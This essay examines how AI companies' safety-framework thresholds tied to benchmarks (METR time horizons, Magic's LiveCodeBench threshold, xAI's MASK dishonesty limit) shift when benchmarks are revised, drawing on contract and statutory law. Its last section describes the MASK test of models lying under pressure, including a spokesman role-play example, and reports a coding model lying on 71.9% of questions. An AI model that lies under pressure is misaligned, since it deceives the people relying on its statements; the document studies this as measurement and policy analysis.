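# How to read AI safety commitments when the benchmarks they cite change

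## Why safety commitments cite benchmarks, and how benchmarks change

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its AI models for severe risks and limit those risks. These include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that takes over AI research. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them.

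A framework contains commitments, which are statements that the company will or will not do something. Some of them depend on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring models. The company writes its commitment once, but the benchmark usually belongs to someone else, who keeps correcting, extending and replacing it. After a few such changes, it can be unclear what the company promised to do and at what point.

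### If-then commitments and their three layers

Most commitments of this kind are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described the form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development until they are. These commitments appeal partly because people can accept them while disagreeing about whether or when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects such models next year expects to need the safeguards then, while a sceptic expects to do little beyond some testing.

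Karnofsky's worked example shows how many steps separate the danger from the test. The danger is that AI could provide the expert help that people who want to make chemical or biological weapons now lack, so that many more people could make them. The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the point at which a model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Past that point, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

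Nobody can test for this threshold directly. The ideal experiment would give novices the model, some basic equipment and instructions to build and release the weapon, then compare them with a control group. Testers therefore use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play the AI over chat, then turn the transcripts into automated questions. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the most common method when Karnofsky wrote. The score on such a test is a proxy, a number testers can measure in place of the capability or the risk.

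The cheap tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold. A model that does well may have the capability, or it may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer that has the company act when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. A company whose model passes the cited score may argue, perhaps correctly, that the model still cannot do the dangerous thing, but that argument is irrelevant if the score was set to provide a buffer.

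### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

Most companies leave the numbers out of their commitments. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and the ones METR quotes are mainly verbal. Anthropic's depends on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. METR singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Magic promised to act once its models reached 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and xAI set a limit on its models' measured dishonesty.

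The case for numerical thresholds grew out of criticism of verbal ones. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that critics find the capability levels loosely defined, and that reasonable observers could differ over what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance". A threshold is a poor trigger if people can interpret it differently. The British government had recommended "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words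 like "severe" and "acceptable". The paper proposes that each company choose measurable proxies for risk and for the strength of its safeguards, and that once the risk measure reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure must reach its own.

By that standard, Magic and xAI were doing roughly what the critics wanted. But a score of 50% on a named benchmark is easy to check only at first, because its meaning later depends on what the benchmark's maintainers do. A verbal threshold such as "significantly help" is hard to apply from the start, and about as hard three years later. Verbal thresholds can drift too. OpenAI, for one, anticipated this and measures a model's help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021. Without that date, the bar would rise whenever ordinary tools improved.

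### How a benchmark changes

An edition is a version of a benchmark with its own tasks and scoring rule. Maintainers release a new edition when they add, drop or rewrite tasks. Re-grading means they change how they score the answers but leave the tasks largely alone. A split divides one benchmark into several successors or variants that give different scores. Withdrawal happens when the maintainer, or the benchmark's main user, declares that people should stop using it. Saturation happens without anyone deciding it, when models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them or rules anything out.

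METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, changed in most of these ways in 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January METR (2026) replaced the original suite of 170 tasks, Time Horizon 1, with one of 228, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring function had errors, or a model could game the task. It then measured some of the same models again.

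| Model | Original edition (minutes) | Revised edition (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

Suppose a company had promised to tighten its security once a model's time horizon passed three hours. GPT-5 would have been 42 minutes below that threshold on the original edition and 34 minutes above it on the revised one, though the model itself had not changed. Claude Opus 4.5 would have crossed a five-hour threshold in the same way. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so no single conversion factor could have adjusted a threshold to the revised edition. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean the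 revised edition measures a slightly different quantity. It considers the new suite better overall and the change worth making. That is surely right for METR's purposes, but the change would have made a policy with a three-hour threshold harder to apply.

The shift was also smaller than the measurement error. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes on the original edition and from 117 to 480 on the revised one, so both intervals include three hours (180 minutes). The best estimate on the original edition was below three hours, but the true value could have been above it. If a commitment depends only on the best estimate, measurement error can determine whether the company has to act. If the company had instead promised to act when the upper end of the interval passed three hours, GPT-5 would have triggered the commitment on either edition.

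In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. For each model it fits a curve for the chance *p* of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length *t* at which *p* is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which flattened every curve slightly and raised *h* for strong models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained in a post on its modelling assumptions. No attempt was re-graded, but the effect on a threshold written in hours is the same as if some had been, because the same attempts at the same tasks now give a lower horizon.

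The same post reports how results change without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. A cautious tester might drop them in case models had seen them in training. For most models, this moves the horizon by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than the model before it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, but it also thinks that using only the private tasks would have been reasonable. Whether the model crossed a ten-hour threshold would therefore have depended on which of two defensible task sets METR used.

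The suite saturated within weeks. On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its current figures, saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing suite. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and at its January release only 31 took eight hours or more. For 26 of those 31, METR had estimated the human time without timing anybody. A company that had promised to act when a model reached 20 hours could not have relied on the suite to show when that happened. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that bear on AI research as "getting harder to measure".

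A benchmark's scale can mislead even when the benchmark doesn't change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A threshold set at "ten times today's level" requires very different amounts of progress depending on where today's level falls on the scale.

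### Three readings of one pledge

Suppose a company pledges, "We will pause if a model scores above 50% on Test T," when Test T has only one edition. The company's model later scores 46%. The test's maintainers then issue edition 2, on which the same model scores 58%. Later, they split the tasks in edition 1 into two equal halves, and the model scores 64% on the first half and 28% on the second.

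There are three ways to read the company's commitment. On a fixed-edition reading, it refers to the benchmark as it stood when the company made the commitment. On a current-edition reading, it refers to whatever edition is in use when someone applies the commitment. On a purpose reading, it refers to the risk the benchmark was meant to detect, and the score is evidence of that risk.

| Reading | When edition 2 appears | When edition 1 is split |
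|---|---|---|
| Fixed-edition | 46%, no pause | 46% on the halves together, no pause |
| Current-edition | 58%, pause | Pause if edition 2 is still in use; unclear if the halves have replaced it |
| Purpose | Depends on why the score rose | Depends on which half tracks the risk |

The fixed-edition result is stable because the two halves together make up the old test, and their scores of 64 and 28 average to 46. It will stay stable as long as somebody can run both halves.

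Under the current-edition reading, the new edition triggers the pause immediately. The split is harder to interpret. If the halves have become the version everyone uses, "Test T" now refers to two tests, and the model is above 50% on one of them. The company never wrote a rule for this case, so someone has to supply one. If exceeding 50% on either half is enough, the company must pause. If the model has to exceed 50% on both, or on average, the company may continue.

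The purpose reading doesn't settle whether the company should pause until one knows more about the tasks. If edition 1 contained questions with wrong answer keys, which a competent model was bound to fail, and edition 2 removed them, then 46% understated the model's ability and the company should pause. If the maintainers instead swapped hard questions for easy ones, 58% on the new edition might show no more ability than 46% on the old. The tasks also determine which half of the benchmark matters more. If the first half holds the long, multi-step tasks that worried the company, 64% would be the relevant score. If it holds questions whose answers had been circulating online, the 28% on the unseen half would be better evidence.

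The fixed-edition reading keeps a number together with its test. Whoever chose 50% presumably had edition 1's difficulty in mind, and METR's revision shows how much the same number can shift when the tasks change. But this reading preserves mistakes. A fixed-edition reader of a time-horizon threshold would have to keep using METR's faulty curve after METR had repaired it. Old editions also leak into training data, and eventually people stop running them.

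Reading a commitment as referring to the benchmark's current edition means that it includes any repairs to the benchmark, and this fits how people ordinarily use a benchmark's name. But it also lets the maintainers, who promised nothing, unintentionally tighten or loosen the company's obligation. A company that maintains the benchmark itself can loosen its own obligation.

Reading a commitment by its purpose stays closest to what people outside the company care about. But the company will usually be the one applying that reading, at the moment when a pause would hurt it most, and it will have the best access to arguments that the score is misleading. Karnofsky's buffer offers some protection. If the commitment was partly meant to prompt action before the capability was certain, doubt about whether the capability has arrived is no reason to disregard the score. A company relying on purpose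 would have to show that the test is no longer a fair warning, which is harder than raising doubt about the capability.

### What contract law offers

Courts have dealt with this sort of problem for much longer than AI companies have. Long contracts often tie payments to a rate or index that a third party publishes, and judges have had to decide what the parties owe when the publisher changes or discontinues it. Most safety commitments are not contracts, but the reasoning from these cases carries over, and opposing litigants with money at stake have tested it for generations.

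A judge reads an agreement objectively, asking what its words would convey to a reasonable reader who knew the background, and gives little or no weight to what one side privately had in mind. The leading recent English statement of this approach is the UK Supreme Court's *Wood v. Capita Insurance Services Limited* (2017), in which Lord Hodge wrote that textualism and contextualism "are not conflicting paradigms". Judges use both, and the mix depends on the document. Where skilled professionals negotiated a detailed agreement, judges may rely mainly on the text. They give the background more weight where a document is informal, brief or drafted without professional help. A judge weighing rival meanings can also ask which makes better commercial sense, while remembering that a party may have agreed to something that later turned out badly for it.

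Capita bought a specialist car insurance broker, and the sellers agreed to cover losses "following and arising out of claims or complaints registered with the FSA", then the financial regulator, about mis-selling before the sale. RPC's *Contractual interpretation* (2017), a law firm's note on the case, sets out the clause. After the purchase, the broker found signs of mis-selling in its own records and reported itself to the regulator, which had it compensate customers, though none had complained. This was the kind of loss Capita had feared, but the clause did not mention self-reporting, and the court held that the sellers did not have to pay. The agreement also gave Capita broader warranties against mis-selling, with a two-year limit, and the court did not find it unreasonable for the indemnity to last longer but have a narrower trigger. A judge can therefore use a clause's purpose to choose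 between meanings its words allow, but not to replace its trigger with a better one.

American law is similar. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines interpretation in section 200 as finding the meaning of a promise or agreement. Under section 201, if the parties understood a term differently and only one had reason to know what the other meant, the other party's meaning prevails. Under section 202, judges read words in light of all the circumstances, give great weight to the parties' principal purpose if they can establish it, and give technical terms their technical meaning. Under section 203, they prefer a reading that makes every term reasonable, lawful and effective to one that leaves a term with no effect, and they give specific terms more weight than general ones. Under section 206, they generally prefer the reasonable meaning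 that goes against whoever supplied the words.

These rules narrow the possible readings of the pledge about Test T but don't quite settle which is right. The company named no edition, so the wording leaves the question open and the background matters next. If the maintainers were already reissuing the test every few months when the company made its pledge, a reasonable reader would expect the name to mean the current edition. If there had only ever been one edition, and the company had published its reasons for choosing 50% on it, the fixed-edition reading is much stronger. But if edition 1 became impossible to run, that reading would leave the pledge with no effect, which is a reason to avoid it under section 203. In a close case, section 206 tends to support the reading that requires a pause, since the company alone wrote the sentence.

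### Where the analogy is weak

In a contract, each side gives something up. Nobody paid for a safety framework, so there is no price from which to infer how much protection it was meant to provide. Section 201 compares what two parties understood, but a safety framework has one author and an indefinite public instead of a second party. The objective approach reduces this difficulty, because a judge can ask how a reasonable reader would understand a sentence whether or not anyone signed it, but it doesn't give anyone standing to object.

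The most serious difference from a contract is that a company can change its safety commitment alone, which a party to a contract normally cannot do. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for revision, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clear justification. A company that dislikes what its commitment requires can publish a new one, however the old one is interpreted.

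Interpretation is still needed to tell whether a company has applied its pledge or amended it. If the best reading of the Test T pledge required a pause, and the company carried on while saying it was applying the pledge, then it changed its promise without announcing the change. Outsiders can ask for the company's reasons and hold the change against it only if they notice it.

A public promise can also have legal effect without a contract. Under promissory estoppel (Restatement section 90), a court may enforce a promise if the maker should have expected others to rely on it, someone did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. A member of the public would struggle to show such reliance on a safety framework, though a business customer might be able to. Consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive customers about things that matter to them, and securities law forbids them to mislead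 investors. Under either, the usual complaint would be that the statement was false or misleading when the company made it, not that the company later broke its word. California's SB 53 goes further by exposing large developers to fines for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

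## Magic's promise to act at 50% on LiveCodeBench

Magic, a small American company that trains AI models to write software, published its AGI Readiness Policy in mid-2024. In it, Magic promised to act when one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test made of programming-contest problems. Magic didn't name an edition, and the test's maintainers had designed it to keep growing. But Magic gave more context for its threshold than the imaginary company did in its pledge about Test T, and some of it bears on which edition Magic meant.

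### What Magic has to do, and when

Magic measures a model at the end of a training run. If the model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, Magic must write a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards into its policy before substantial further development or any public release. If Magic has not developed adequate evaluations by then, it must halt development until they are ready. METR quotes both clauses in its comparison of frameworks.

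The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that keep themselves running and make copies of themselves, and potentially biological weapons. For cyberattacks, Magic's capability threshold includes cutting an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Contest problems don't directly measure anything like that. The 50% score determines when Magic starts testing for such capabilities, and a model that reaches it may prove harmless.

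Magic also explained where the number came from. It compares its models with public ones to judge whether they might set a new state of the art in dangerous capabilities, and it listed the best public scores at the time, which Stelling and colleagues reproduce:

| Model | Score | Dates of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | April 2024 to 1 June 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 43.9% | May 2023 to 1 June 2024 |
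| GPT-4o | 43.4% | November 2023 to 1 June 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 38.8% | May 2023 to 1 June 2024 |
| DeepSeekCoder-V2 | 38.1% | December 2023 to 1 June 2024 |

"Based on these scores", Magic set its threshold at 50%, just above the best public model. Stelling and colleagues object that Magic never justified LiveCodeBench as an indicator of risk, so the choice looks arbitrary. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but the 50% figure has a clear basis in the public models' scores.

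Magic added an "alternative threshold definition" based on private benchmarks of software engineering. The same commitments apply if its model outperforms the best public systems on these benchmarks by a significant margin, the size of which Magic does not disclose. The clause on telling the board covers models that exceed the thresholds "on the public and private benchmarks", which could mean that a model has to exceed both. Since Magic called the private thresholds an alternative, the better reading is that exceeding either is enough.

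The board receives the scores every quarter, but Magic did not promise to show them to anyone else, and Stelling and colleagues rated Magic zero on sharing results. Magic may raise the threshold if public evidence emerges that models scoring above it can spread without catastrophic risk, and it may change the benchmarks. The board must approve either change, with input from outside security and safety advisers.

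Magic does not appear to have published a LiveCodeBench score. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published frameworks, had update entries for four other companies' policies but none for Magic's. Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), posted in September, that it plans an updated policy covering deployment gates and safety requirements during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The post also describes V5, a new base model (one that has only learned to predict text). Magic reports that V5 predicts unseen text better than every publicly available open base model it tested.

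V5 also raises a question about when to test, whichever edition of LiveCodeBench is used. Magic promised to test at the end of a training run, but it considers tests that sample a base model's answers unreliable, and LiveCodeBench is such a test. The first meaningful score would therefore come after reinforcement learning. Magic has reported that after a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, V5 solved 72% of a private set of competition problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model. With similar training on code, V5 would very probably pass 50% on any release of LiveCodeBench. Magic intends to scale up reinforcement learning next, which looks like the "substantial further model development" that has to wait for the evaluations once a model has passed 50%. Outsiders can't tell whether any model has passed 50% or whether the evaluations are ready.

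### A test whose score depends on dates

LiveCodeBench's maintainers collect problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and label each with its release date. Testers can score a model only on problems released after its training data ended, so it cannot have memorised them. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, has an accompanying web page with a slider for choosing the period. Moving the start from May to September 2023 visibly changes the results, and the page blurs models that may have seen some of the problems. Magic uses the pass@1 score, which is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt.

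The releases are cumulative. Release 2 has 511 problems and ends in May 2024, which matches the end date in Magic's list. Release 6 has 1,055 problems, dated May 2023 to April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. More than half of release 6 therefore did not exist when Magic chose its 50% threshold. *USA* still used release 6 in September 2026, when the newest problems in it were about 17 months old.

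A model's score can vary a lot between windows. In its Qwen3 technical report of May 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team listed a score of 70.7% on release 5 for its largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Two months later, the team reported 55.7% for the same model on problems dated February to May 2025. Test settings may account for part of this 15-point gap, but it is larger than the whole spread of scores in Magic's list.

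Sampling error matters too. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the window holds *n* problems, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Release 3 added about a hundred problems in two months, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two-month window probably held a similar number. With *p* near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs about 10 points either way. The gap between 48.8% and 50% is about one problem. Using all 1,055 problems narrows the interval to 3 points either way, but includes problems that newer models have probably seen. The clean window is shortest for the newest models, which most need testing.

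A model can do worse on recent problems even if it hadn't memorised the older ones. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions that were all resolved after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as memorisation. Contest problems depend less on the news, but their difficulty can vary from one contest to the next. A falling score on LiveCodeBench can therefore mean that the old problems had leaked, which made the old score too high, or that the new ones are harder, which makes the new score too low to compare with a threshold set on older problems.

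By 2026, strong models scored far above 50%. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 87.7% on release 6 of LiveCodeBench for MAI-Thinking-1, which it describes as among the strongest models of its size.

In June 2025, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues published *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a harder test with a similar name. It uses problems from Codeforces and international contests, annotated by medallists from programming olympiads. The best model they tested without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, so moving a 50% threshold to this test would loosen it greatly. But a different group made the test, and the maintainers of LiveCodeBench did not issue it as a release, so it is not an edition of LiveCodeBench under any of the three readings. Magic could adopt it only by changing its benchmark, which needs the board's approval.

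### Which problems count towards the 50%

Magic described its reference scores as covering the period from each model's "estimated knowledge cut-off date to latest LiveCodeBench evaluation set". This is the best textual evidence that the 50% applies to the current edition of the test, because Magic knew the test would grow, used the word "latest", and gave a method for choosing problems that can be applied to any future model. But the phrase appears in a sentence about scores "as of publishing", and Magic derived the 50% from those scores. The wording therefore suggests that the set of problems should be updated as the test changes, even though the 50% threshold was based on the test as it stood in mid-2024.

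Suppose Magic trained a model in mid-2025 on data that ended in January of that year. The model scores 62% on the 2023–24 problems, many of which were in its training data, and 45% on problems from after January 2025. A fixed-edition reader would say the model has passed 50% and Magic must act, while a current-edition reader, following the "latest" method, would say it is 5 points short.

Something close to this happened with Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, the Qwen team tested it on problems from February to May of that year, and it scored 48.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 48.8% in Magic's list. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 eleven months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and presented it as the best coding model in the world. The Qwen team is a competitor and may not have run the test in the way that suited Claude best. Even so, if Magic had built a model as good as Claude Opus 4 and tested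 it this way, the model would not have reached the 50% threshold under the current-edition reading, although the threshold was designed to catch anything better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A purpose reading of the imaginary model's result depends on why its score fell by 17 points, and Zhang and Stadie's method suggests a way to find out. The tester takes a second model whose training data ended before any of the problems appeared and scores it on both sets. Memorisation can't explain a fall in this model's score, so the fall measures the extra difficulty. If the score drops from 40% to 30%, difficulty explains 10 of the 17 points and leaves 7 for leakage. Subtracting those 7 points from the first model's score on the old problems leaves 55%, which is above the 50% threshold. The estimate assumes that harder contests lower both models' scores by about the same number of points, which becomes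 doubtful when one model is much weaker. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo might have served as the second model, since Magic, in its own list, treats every problem from May 2023 onwards as new to it.

The "latest" method may give no score at all for a model trained in 2026. If the model's training data runs past April 2025, release 6 contains no problems from after the cutoff. Read literally, the promise could then never require Magic to act, which is a strong reason not to read it literally. Loan contracts usually have a fallback clause for an index that stops being published, but Magic wrote none. A tester would have to use problems the model may have seen and accept that the score could be too high, which is a tolerable error when the score serves as a warning.

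Magic's 50% threshold stands until its board raises it, even if competitors' models have improved. A company could argue otherwise from the threshold's purpose. Magic wanted to know when its models might set a new state of the art in dangerous capabilities, and in 2026 a model that scores 60% is nowhere near the state of the art. But Magic foresaw this situation and allowed the board to raise the threshold on public evidence that stronger models are safe. That clause would be unnecessary if the threshold rose automatically whenever competitors improved. METR also read the promise as protective in August 2024, when it summarised the policy as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models without first evaluating them for dangerous capabilities and putting safeguards in place.

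### Frozen and moving references in law

Legislators often define a rule by referring to another text, and courts must decide which version applies when someone amends that text. In *Hassett v. Welch* (1938), the US Supreme Court considered a clause in a 1926 tax act that applied certain estate-tax provisions to past transfers. Congress had since amended one of those provisions, and the government argued that the clause covered the new version too. The Court held that it did not, because a legislature that adopts a specific provision adopts the text as it then stands, unless it clearly intends to include later changes.

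A general reference, by contrast, follows later changes in the law it refers to. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), people living near a coal-fired power plant in India sued the international organisation that had financed it. A 1945 statute gave such organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost absolute in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments in US courts over commercial activities. The Supreme Court held that the statute referred to the law of foreign immunity in general, so the organisations' immunity had narrowed along with the governments'. Justice Breyer, the only dissenter, argued that Congress had wanted to shield these organisations so that they could do their work, and that this purpose supported keeping the immunity of 1945.

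"LiveCodeBench" resembles both kinds of reference. It is a proper name, like a section number in a statute, which suggests the frozen edition. But its makers promised to keep changing the benchmark, as the law of foreign immunity changes, and Magic's word "latest" also suggests a moving reference. On the wording alone, I would expect a court to lean towards that reading. Neither case, though, involved a number derived from the old version of the text. Under a moving reference, Magic's threshold would stay at 50% while the problems that gave the figure its meaning were replaced.

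Many federal rules incorporate technical standards that private bodies publish. Under 1 CFR 51.1(f), a rule incorporates only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved, and "[f]uture amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." Otherwise, a private committee could change federal law by revising its own document, without the notice and public comment normally required of an agency. The drawback is that some workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s. The same concern about private committees applies to Magic, since LiveCodeBench's maintainers never agreed to decide when the company should stop developing a model.

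The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, offers a third arrangement. Countries' targets cover several greenhouse gases, which the treaty converts into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide using a "global warming potential" for each gas. Scientists revise these factors, and the parties review them regularly under Article 5(3), but a revision applies only to commitment periods adopted afterwards. Methane counted as 21 times carbon dioxide in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, and as 25 times in the second. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one million tonnes of methane would have reported 121 million tonnes under the old factor and 125 million under the new one. Because revisions took effect only in later periods, the parties could set the next targets with the new factor in mind.

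The Kyoto rule suits Magic's threshold best. Magic would fix the benchmark release and the problem dates when it adopts a version of its policy, and use them for every training run until the next version. To move to a new release, it would run some of the old reference models on the new problems, work out which score now corresponds to "just above the best public model of mid-2024", and ask the board to approve that number. Like the fixed-edition reading, this ties the threshold to a specific set of problems, but it also allows repairs and new problems at set times. It also fits what Magic wrote, because changes to the benchmark and the threshold already go through the board.

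The best objection to a frozen test is that its problems leak. They are public and developers train on them, so within a year or two a high score may show little more than memorisation. Every model will eventually cross a threshold on such a test, and people will learn to ignore it. This objection would be decisive if the test had to keep separating safe models from dangerous ones, but Magic's threshold only needs to trigger once. After that, what Magic may do depends on the dangerous-capability evaluations. If memorised answers trigger the threshold too early, Magic has to build those evaluations sooner than strictly necessary, and may have to pause while it finishes them. That could be costly for a small company, but if the threshold triggers too late, Magic may develop and release a dangerous model without having evaluated it.

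### G42's comparison with other companies' models

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, set a threshold without a number. It first runs its models on public and in-house benchmarks relevant to a dangerous capability. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model evaluated as "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If these tests can't rule out the capability, G42 studies the capability in more detail.

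A new edition affects a comparison like this less. If G42 runs both models on the new problems, extra difficulty lowers both scores, and the models usually stay in the same order. When METR revised its time-horizon suite, the scores of the six models compared earlier changed by very different amounts, but their order stayed the same. The gaps between them were less stable, and the two versions of GPT-4 went from about three minutes apart to almost level.

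The order can change when an edition favours one model's skills, as METR's public tasks favoured those of Claude Opus 4.6. Leakage can also distort the comparison. If G42's model has memorised the problems, its score is too high and G42 does more testing than it needed to. If only the outside model has memorised them, G42's model may look safely weaker when it isn't. A lower score on a coding test also doesn't show that a model has less knowledge of pathogens, so much depends on which benchmarks G42 counts as relevant.

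Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors, standards can weaken across the whole industry. The warning applies more to Magic's private benchmarks than to G42's test. Magic asks whether its model is significantly better than the best public systems, so every powerful model that another company releases raises Magic's threshold, whether or not that model is safe. G42 compares its model with one that has already passed a safety evaluation, so a reckless release elsewhere doesn't change the comparison. METR's template for companies behind the frontier includes a similar precaution. The template's lighter measures suit models that are substantially behind the most advanced models "or any hazardous AI models", so trailing the leaders is not enough if weaker models are already dangerous.

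Magic could have written its public threshold the same way, as a promise to act when its model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same problems. That would have preserved the reasoning behind the 50% from one release to the next, but somebody would have needed to be able to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025. DeepSeekCoder-V2, at the bottom of Magic's list, would have been a stricter reference. It would also have been more durable, because its developer released the weights and anyone who kept a copy can still test it on new problems.

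## xAI's limit on dishonesty, and its re-graded test

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, made a simpler promise than Magic's. In its Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) gave its criterion for deploying a system as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. Within a month or so xAI had released a coding model that lied on 71.9% of the test's questions, and another model that passed or failed depending on a setting. It later altered the test, then dropped the limit, and then reported scores under a more lenient grading rule.

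The limit is in the framework's section on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct an AI or shut it down. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive makes this more likely. The framework's only other numerical limit concerns weapons. A deployed system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry.

### How MASK scores a lie

In March 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK, a benchmark designed to separate lying from being wrong. If a model believes a mistake and repeats it, the model is inaccurate but not lying. It lies when it contradicts its own belief, so a tester has to find out both what the model believes and what it tells people.

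xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which describes that model's tests and safeguards, sets out the procedure. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying is advantageous and records its answer, then asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral setting and compares the two answers.

Suppose a tester instructs the model to act as a spokesman for the manufacturer of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in thousands of children. A journalist asks whether the drug was harmful, and the model replies that it was safe. In separate conversations, with no role to play, the model consistently answers that thalidomide caused birth defects. Its reply to the journalist contradicts its belief and counts as a lie.

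If the test has *N* questions, and on *L* of them the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure, then

dishonesty rate = L / N

xAI's version of the test had 1,000 questions. A model can lower its rate by telling the truth, but also by refusing to answer, since a refusal contradicts nothing. It can even do so by giving such inconsistent answers to the neutral questions that it has no belief to contradict. A low rate is therefore not quite the same thing as honesty.

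### Releases on both sides of the limit

Grok 4 was already on the market when xAI set the limit. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, had pointed out on 17 July that it came without a system card, the safety report that other leading developers publish. xAI later published a card with the same date as the framework, giving a dishonesty rate of 43%. In that test, the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, included an instruction to be honest. xAI's leading model was thus already seven percentage points below the limit, so the limit required no improvement.

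Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the same evaluation it had run for Grok 4. xAI suggested that safety training might have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer anything that did not clearly serve a prohibited purpose, since a model trained that way will tend to lie when told to. xAI did not mention its limit on dishonesty. It wrote that the model was for coding and "we do not expect it to be widely used as general-purpose assistant", so the results did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also noted that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks. The model solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges in CyBench, compared with Grok 4's 43%.

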